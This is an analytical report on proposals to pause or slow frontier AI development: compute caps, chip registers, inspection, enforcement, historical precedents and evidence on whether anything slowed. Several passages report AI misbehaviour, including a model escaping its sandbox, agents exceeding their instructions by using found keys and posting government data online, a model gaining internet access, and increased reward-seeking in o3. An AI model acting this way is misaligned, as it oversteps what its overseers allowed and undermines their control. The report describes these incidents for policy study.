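| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

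The treaty would treat any unauthorised run above these limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, which avoids arguments about what a developer intended.

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as many to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models that exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models but could not train them much further. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had, and it made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

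The draft would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on operations would fail without the ban.

### Why a cap on training compute weakens

Regulators based early AI rules on training compute because they could measure it and it roughly predicted a model's capabilities. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes two examples. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ poses a systemic risk. Caputo (2025) adds that pre-training on this scale needs scarce chips and energy, so regulators can see which companies are expanding it.

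The trouble is that a fixed cap allows more capable models every year. If methods become *g* times as efficient each year, a capability that once took *C* operations takes

*C* ÷ *g*ᵗ

after *t* years. Epoch AI estimates the improvement by comparing the capabilities of frontier models with the compute used to train them. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and colleagues, put it at about sixfold a year. At that rate, what took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, two years later. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year.

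The next table converts this into the number of H100s needed to match a 10²⁶-operation model in 100 days, if each chip runs at 40% of its top speed. The last column uses an invented rate of 1.5 for a pause that also restricts research.

| Years later | Methods improve sixfold a year | Threefold | 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 4,800 | 9,600 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 800 | 3,200 | 13,000 |
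| 3 | 130 | 1,100 | 8,600 |
| 4 | 22 | 360 | 5,700 |

Real progress would be less steady than this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven. A discovery like that during a pause could make a carefully chosen limit ineffective with little warning.

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A rule that starts at 10²⁶ would have missed them. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. In January 2025, Trump revoked the 2023 order that used the 10²⁶ threshold, but California's AI safety law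 uses the same number.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. They noted that the count includes reinforcement learning, so the operations aren't hidden in a later stage of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more, and guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5. If he is right, the most dangerous models still need very large sites, at least for now.

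The draft treaty's limit is a hundred times lower, so it would probably still cover every frontier Claude model, but it would also weaken as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations would match today's 10²⁶ in about two and a half years. If it improves threefold a year, that would take a little over four years. The draft therefore lets the coalition's technical director tighten the limits immediately in an emergency. The change lasts 30 days, after which the United States and China must both approve it.

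### Other limits

The common limits that Pachocki proposed in November would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. Researchers often convert it to perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as someone choosing between eight equally likely words. A company can use better pretraining methods to get around a cap on operations, but not a limit on loss, because those methods reduce the loss.

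Reinforcement learning can get around a limit based on loss. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan thinks loss would need to be combined with other measures. He worries, among other things, that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Højmark and colleagues found increased reward-seeking in o3. Limits based on capability tests would count the capability gains from reinforcement learning, but Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

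Dean and Larsen propose a cap on the share of compute used for capability research. To allow checks, a company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute classed this way had gone to capability research, the chance of the sample including at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If 2% had, the chance would be about 45%.

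That calculation assumes a reader could recognise the mislabelled project from an honest description. Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their scheme is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, for instance by using chips elsewhere that the log leaves out. They think extra auditing could cut the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company limited to 20% could use 26%, which is 30% more than allowed.

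According to Parekh, Amodei's proposed speed limit would legally require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. An inspector could check this without counting chips, but would have to know when training finished and what the company's staff and agents did with the model afterwards. Only someone inside the company, such as an embedded evaluator, can see that.

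| | Draft treaty | Embedded evaluators | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | American and Chinese inspectors, with help from intelligence agencies | An outside group such as METR | Evaluators or a regulator |
| What they examine | Chips, training code, data and researchers' work | Training processes, incidents and safety commitments | When a model was finished and how the company used it |
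| What they could miss | Small hidden clusters | Companies that don't admit them | Research done with older models or early versions |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists things its evaluators would monitor, including how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. These are better evidence of recursive self-improvement than a count of operations. But evaluators can't discover a secret site belonging to another company or country, and the Chinese government has little reason to trust an American non-profit that Anthropic invited in.

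### Finding and registering the chips

Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. It would then submit a register listing the chips' type, number and location, and their serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction.

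Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Such a cluster could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. Large data centres would remain privately owned and stay where they are. Owners of small clusters might have to move them into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Larger computing sites would be easier for inspectors to find. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide because of their buildings and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. For smaller sites, they would rely on the host country's police, sales records and interviews with technicians, with foreign inspectors watching the process.

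Even an excellent register would miss some chips. The world has roughly 20 million H100 equivalents, so if the register missed one in a thousand, 20,000 would be unaccounted for. Those 20,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months if they were brought together at one site. A site with 1,000 chips, which agencies might not find, could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in a month.

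New chips are easier to track because almost all of them come from one foundry in Taiwan. The draft would track them from the factory to installation in a declared facility, and it would stop production at any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor. China would object to Taiwan signing as a state, but Taiwan could accept inspections under a separate arrangement. It already allows nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although it is outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

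### Checking what the chips are doing

Under a pause, a data centre could still run finished models for customers, so inspectors would have to distinguish this from training. Occasional visits wouldn't be enough, because a declared site with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. The draft gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips and requires them to be present and give approval before any run above 10²² operations begins.

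| What governments want to check | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Whether a very large data centre exists | Satellite images and power data, available now |
| Whether its chips match the register | Inspectors on site, available now |
| Whether it is training a model | Inspectors with continuing access to the chips and code; some of the methods still need work |
| Whether it is training a model, without inspectors there | New security features in the chips, two to five years to develop |

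Outsiders can already carry out satellite checks. Cottier and Bye estimated the computing power of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia from satellite images, without Huawei's help.

Traffic between chips can help inspectors tell training from ordinary use. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's weights, while a finished model usually runs on a much smaller group. Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2024) examined chips that could communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of neighbours. Such chips could still run finished models, but companies would struggle to combine them for a large training run. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because much of the work consists of a model producing answers, as it does for customers.

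*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that rival states could eventually combine six largely independent methods to detect violations. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. The paper warns that engineers have yet to build or stress-test some of the technology. For illustration, if each method independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the three that depend on people would together catch it 87.5% of the time, and all six about 98%. These figures would be too high if one deception could defeat several methods at once.

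The estimate of two to five years comes from a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues on "secure, governable chips". That figure is for features that could resist a capable government that is trying to cheat but would face severe consequences if caught. Less secure versions might take only months. Scher and colleagues had seen little progress on such chips by late 2025, and thought that adding the features to existing chips could take another one to two years. The total would be three to seven years from when serious work begins. If methods improved sixfold a year, then after three years 130 chips could do what now takes 29,000.

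Some of this work may begin for other reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei supports three bills on chips, including the Chip Security bill. As introduced in 2025, it would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. The requirement is meant to catch smugglers, but a treaty register would need the same information.

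### Responding to violations

The draft treaty calls for diplomacy and economic sanctions first, and allows countries to disrupt or disable a dangerous project if these fail. Keeping chips in declared facilities makes them easier to shut down as well as to monitor.

Other countries would have little time to respond to a violation. A government that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations there in about a month, whereas sanctions often take years to change a government's behaviour. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving chips in existence makes a quick violation possible. If countries dismantled their chips and factories instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the use of existing AI.

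The threat of force is much less believable against the two leading members, the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, so neither is likely to bomb the other's data centres. The main deterrent to breaking the pause would be knowing that the other country would resume training too. This would work if both governments thought a race would be disastrous, but not if one of them expected to win it.

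The United States and China are far from any such arrangement. In early October, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington would propose an AI incident warning system with China (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Such a system would carry only what each government chose to report, but it would at least give them a way to raise suspicions.

### Deciding when to resume

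Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need several years' record of solving problems in their field, and experts would need to agree that their methods work on superintelligence. Countries would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

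None of these is a measurement, so somebody would have to judge when the world had met them. The United States and China could each prolong the pause by vetoing a higher limit. That is sensible if the main danger is resuming too early. But it also lets a country that benefits from the pause keep it going, and a frustrated partner might then leave the treaty.

Governments might also have to end the pause before it was safe to do so. If they came to believe that a secret project was close to superintelligence, they would have to weigh that risk against the risk of dropping the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

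### Would enforcement need mass surveillance?

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He would exempt specialised systems such as DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Hendrycks said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said on the same panel that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*).

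The usual reply is that only a few very large sites need watching. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which ordinary people don't own. A government could inspect the sites that have them without reading anyone's messages, much as it inspects nuclear plants. This is a good answer to Hodak for a pause like the one Hendrycks described, provided the pause is short.

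The reply is weaker for the draft treaty, which covers clusters of 17 chips as well as giant data centres. The treaty would also require monitoring researchers for the ideas they work on, though Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. They would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to check that these researchers weren't working on forbidden topics.

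Hodak's objection gets stronger over time. With sixfold progress a year, 22 chips costing about $700,000 at 2025 prices would be enough after four years. Scher and colleagues themselves write that if progress continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor these computers, and think it would be wrong to try. So a long pause would need either some control over research now or much wider surveillance later.

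They also argue that carrying on as before is the greater threat to freedom, since it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near has no reason to accept this trade.

### Four earlier cases

Governments and scientists have stopped or restricted dangerous research before.

| Case | Who agreed | What anyone checked | How long it lasted | How it ended |
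|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Molecular biologists, voluntarily | Nothing formal; colleagues knew each other's work | About seven months | A conference at Asilomar, California, agreed safety rules |
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, by separate declarations | Each country's own instruments, with no inspections | Nearly three years | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
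| US funding pause on gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | The US government, for research it paid for | Grant applications and existing grants | Just over three years | The government began reviewing risky projects individually |
| Nuclear safeguards | Nearly every country, under treaties and agreements with the IAEA | Nuclear material and declared facilities | Since the late 1950s | Still in force |

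The recombinant DNA case is the closest parallel to the warnings from AI companies, because the researchers themselves asked for the pause. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, such as those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. They were a small group, relied mostly on public grants and expected a conference within months to decide what came next. AI companies have far more money at stake and no agreed date or test for resuming. Biologists could also contain their experiments with sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, whereas containment has already failed with some AI agents.

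The nuclear test moratorium is the best comparison for a pause between rival states. Each side could detect large explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but small underground tests were easy to mistake for earthquakes. Large data centres would similarly be easier to detect than small clusters. The Soviet Union prepared in secret to resume testing, then carried out more than 50 tests in about two months in autumn 1961, including the largest explosion in history. A country could also prepare in secret for the end of an AI pause. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, largely because the three governments couldn't agree on how to check for them. An AI agreement might also cover only what countries can detect. The comparison is limited because a country that stops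 training gives up the better models it was hoping for, while one that stops nuclear tests still has working weapons.

The gain-of-function pause covered new federal funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Like a limit on AI capabilities, it depended on predicting what an experiment would produce. Officials soon exempted several projects, including some on MERS. The government could enforce the pause by withholding money, but that wouldn't work on AI companies, which raise their money from investors and customers. The pause didn't bind other countries, and it ended without anyone showing that the research was safe.

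Nuclear safeguards are the main model for inspecting AI chips. Both kinds of inspection rely on scarce materials, declared sites and regular visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Inspecting only what a country declares is dangerous. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the agency later gained wider powers to look elsewhere. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later.

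Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium, since no country can dig them out of the ground. But a finished model is only a file, which a thief could copy onto a few hard drives. The IAEA has assumed for decades that a country needs about 8 kilograms of plutonium for a bomb. Inspectors of AI chips would have to keep lowering their threshold, because training a model of a given capability takes fewer chips over time.

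## Have the calls slowed anything down?

OpenAI stopped part of its training twice in 2026, for about 25 days in all, but AI progress overall shows no sign of slowing. Both halts followed security failures, and rival companies kept releasing stronger models. The US government and six companies agreed on safety checks but set no limit on speed. A modest slowdown could have gone unnoticed, because the usual measures are too crude to detect one within three months.

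### What would count as a slowdown

A company can stop a training run without slowing AI down, for instance if its researchers use the time to prepare a better run. Calls to pause or slow AI have worked only if AI with a particular ability arrives later than it would have without them. Nobody can observe when it would have arrived otherwise, so any estimate of the delay is partly a guess.

Comparing progress before and after September doesn't show whether the calls slowed it, because progress was speeding up anyway. Suppose a capability index was rising by 2 points a month in the summer, and AI-assisted research would have raised that to 4 points by the autumn. If the companies held back and the index rose by 3 points a month, they would have given up a quarter of their progress, but an observer would see only that progress was 50% faster than in the summer.

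A slowdown could also have nothing to do with safety. On 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because its Astra model was using so much computing power. A company that short of chips might train less regardless of its views on extinction.

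Releases also lag behind decisions about training. A model released in October may have finished most of its training before September, so even a complete halt in September might barely change that autumn's releases.

### The letter of 2023

An earlier call, the open letter of March 2023, asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading company agreed. Google released PaLM 2 that May. In July, Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released Llama 2, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI.

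None of these models clearly surpassed GPT-4, though. Apart from OpenAI's own updates, GPT-4 had no serious rivals until around the beginning of 2024. Most of the companies were still catching up, which could have looked like a quiet pause to anyone watching only the best model on the market. Sam Altman had also said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Epoch AI estimates that, meanwhile, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year.

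The political response focused on testing. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect the model weights, and in November Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Neither the promises nor the summit limited how fast anyone could train more capable models.

### OpenAI's two halts

OpenAI announced its first halt to training on 18 August 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Axios reported that the halt covered only some reinforcement learning, for two weeks, so ABC News' headline, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), is more precise than Heath's.

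On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that such a model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company released Astra within about ten days, with stronger safeguards. The August halt delayed that release little, if at all.

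In a second, broader halt, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The public learned of it about five days after it began, hours after OpenAI disclosed a different set of incidents. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, describes agents that had gone beyond their instructions over the summer. On a Department of Education site, some found keys for accessing government data but gathered only public information. Others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online.

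OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to have to pause again. This resembles the triggered pause that some campaigners favour, except that the trigger was a containment failure and OpenAI itself decided when it had done enough.

The two halts lasted about 25 days in total, so they delayed OpenAI by at most that long. If about 94% of progress continued, as in the AI Futures Project's model of a postponed training run, the delay would be a day and a half (25 × 0.06). The true figure is probably closer to the low end for August and somewhat higher for September, when OpenAI stopped more of its work. The delay applies only to OpenAI, and Anthropic released a stronger version of its Opus model during OpenAI's training halt or very close to it.

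It's also doubtful that the calls caused the halts. The Hugging Face breach led to the August halt and was one of Amodei's reasons for writing his essay, so the halt and the essay would have appeared together even if neither influenced the other. The calls may have made it easier for OpenAI to stop without looking weak. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting Altman discussed going further, with a voluntary pause that would include rival companies, but no joint pause has followed.

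The halts changed how OpenAI trains its models. On 28 September, with training still stopped, the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes these will eventually become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power companies use. On 23 October, it said that frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). By 18 November, it also had a system that automatically stops a job if a model reaches the internet and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

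These rules may slow OpenAI somewhat. Agents learning to use the web might have to practise on copies of it, and a model now needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. But the rules are meant to let training continue more safely, so any slowdown would be a side effect.

### Inspectors and other voluntary steps

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as he had promised in September. OpenAI started its own version on 16 November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover a secure on-site workplace, disputes, publication and "cool off periods". These periods may partly address David Karpf's worry that evaluators will hope for jobs at the companies they inspect.

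Including Transluce is a good sign, because a company looking for a compliant inspector would probably have chosen someone else. In September, Transluce had said publicly that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack a Department of Education website, which OpenAI had not confirmed.

Anthropic's other steps are more tentative. Amodei calls them "first steps" towards following his proposed legislation voluntarily, which the company hopes to formalise over time. One was a trial of a short delay before using new models for research, which Anthropic can end whenever a competitor gets too close.

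OpenAI has been slower to say what pacing would involve. In October it published detailed proposals on cybersecurity, but wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that concrete proposals for pacing the frontier would come "soon". Jakub Pachocki suggested common limits in November.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from six companies. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI, and Greg Brockman, its president, for OpenAI. The chief executives of Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Google (Sundar Pichai) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang) also signed. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI in general, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term the same day.

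The text fits on a page, with the signatures on another, and has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensures that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
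2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, it includes no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

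The table compares the accord with the five principles for legislation that Amodei published in November.

| Amodei's principle | Closest part of the accord |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies monitor capabilities and alignment |
| Testing and auditing | An internal team and an outside auditor check the controls |
| Embedded evaluators | The outside auditor could do this job, but has no stated right to employee-like access |
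| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement | None |
| Pacing the frontier as a whole | None |

None of the four layers requires a company to train more slowly or wait between models. The duty to fix problems comes closest to doing so, because a company that followed it strictly would have to stop when it found a fault it couldn't repair.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu critically summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*", but Trump himself praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The vice-president also favoured working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start",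 although at the meeting he adopted some of the president's language, saying "we can win safely" (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

A New York Times report that day gave the critics some support. According to Basu, it revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team is of little use if executives can ignore it. A board committee that hears from the team directly might do better, so the fourth layer could matter more than the first three. Sacks also has a point, since the companies have now made a public promise that people can cite against them. But the accord gives nobody the power to respond if a company breaks that promise.

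### Trump, Congress and the European Union

Trump has become more willing to talk about safeguards, but not about slowing AI development. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. After Xi Jinping's visit later that month, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported.

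By early November the US president was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. A president who thinks of AI as a race can accept audits because they need not reduce the US lead, but a limit on the speed of development might reduce it.

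Congress has discussed several bills that could affect the pace of AI, but has not passed a limit on it. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced one that would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before deploying them. That could delay a release, but it would not directly restrict a company's use of the model in its own research. The chip bills that Amodei supports would make export controls easier to enforce and would mainly slow China. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposes a moratorium. In *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026), he predicted that the White House meeting would go down as "one of the most historic" ever held.

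Legislators also had little detail to work with. Even Amodei's November principles were, in his words, "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation".

The European Commission called for global rules on AI in September, but the European Union was giving companies more time to comply with its own. An amendment in force since July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The Act's separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models require developers to assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents, but don't restrict how quickly they can move to the next model.

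The clearest case so far of a government slowing an AI company down is the suspension of two Anthropic models under American export controls. The suspension came before the September calls.

### The hotline with China

During Xi's visit, the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House said the next round would take place by November, while China's State Council said it would be in November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports.

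Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) called the meeting "short on breakthroughs". It noted that Xi stressed the need for human control of AI, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the danger. The brief announcement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) doesn't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

A hotline can stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It doesn't make accidents less likely, and neither country agreed to develop AI more slowly. It may still help them slow down later, since two governments that have never exchanged information about AI incidents are unlikely to begin by inspecting each other's data centres.

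### Releases, chips and capability scores

The calls do not appear to have slowed the industry substantially. A substantial slowdown should have made new models less frequent or their improvements smaller, and the available evidence suggests that neither happened.

| Measure | Latest evidence | Direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier releases | Four Google models in seven weeks, to 18 November | Faster | Companies decide what counts as a new model |
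| Computing power of AI chips sold | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Unknown since September | Data end in mid-2026 |
| Capability scores | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points above its predecessor | Still rising | Nobody knows what the score would have been |
| Research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete alone (two to four hours) | 46% in October, 23% in March | Rising | Researchers choose which tasks to hand over |

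Google released four models in seven weeks, an average gap of at most 16 days. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, said Google's release schedule was continuing to accelerate. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and had reached GPT-6.2 by November, despite the halt in between. It also released a specialised hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, according to the list of announcements in OpenAI's *Safety*.

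More releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. A company can split one advance into several versions, or release a cheaper model that is no more capable. GPT-6.2 Sol, for example, matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis. Lower cost is progress, but it is little evidence of whether the most powerful systems are advancing more slowly. Google was also behind its two main rivals on some measures, and a company trying to catch up has its own reasons to hurry.

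Small changes in the number of releases would be hard to interpret. Suppose the leading companies release an average of six important models in twelve weeks, about the time between Amodei's first essay and early December. If releases happen at random, the number will often be two or three above or below that (the standard deviation is the square root of six, or 2.4). A 25% slowdown would reduce the expected number to four or five, which could easily happen by chance without any slowdown.

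The chip figures can't yet show whether the September calls had any effect. Companies order chips and plan data centres long in advance, so sales over the next few quarters will mostly reflect decisions made before September. The largest buyers raised their spending forecasts in October, which suggests they did not expect to need fewer chips. The figures do show that growth can slow without anyone asking for it. Growth in computing power sold fell from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while no pause was in force.

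Capability scores are a more direct measure, but we can't compare them with the scores companies would have reached without the calls to slow down. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its historical rate, as METR estimated, but would otherwise have progressed at 2.2 times that rate, that is a slowdown of about 9%, which no public score would reveal.

No indicator clearly shows a slowdown. The evidence rules out a large, industry-wide drop in the rate of releases since September, but not a small delay hidden by faster research. The halts at OpenAI probably caused such a delay at that company, but the most likely reason for the halts is that a model got onto the internet, rather than the calls for a slowdown.
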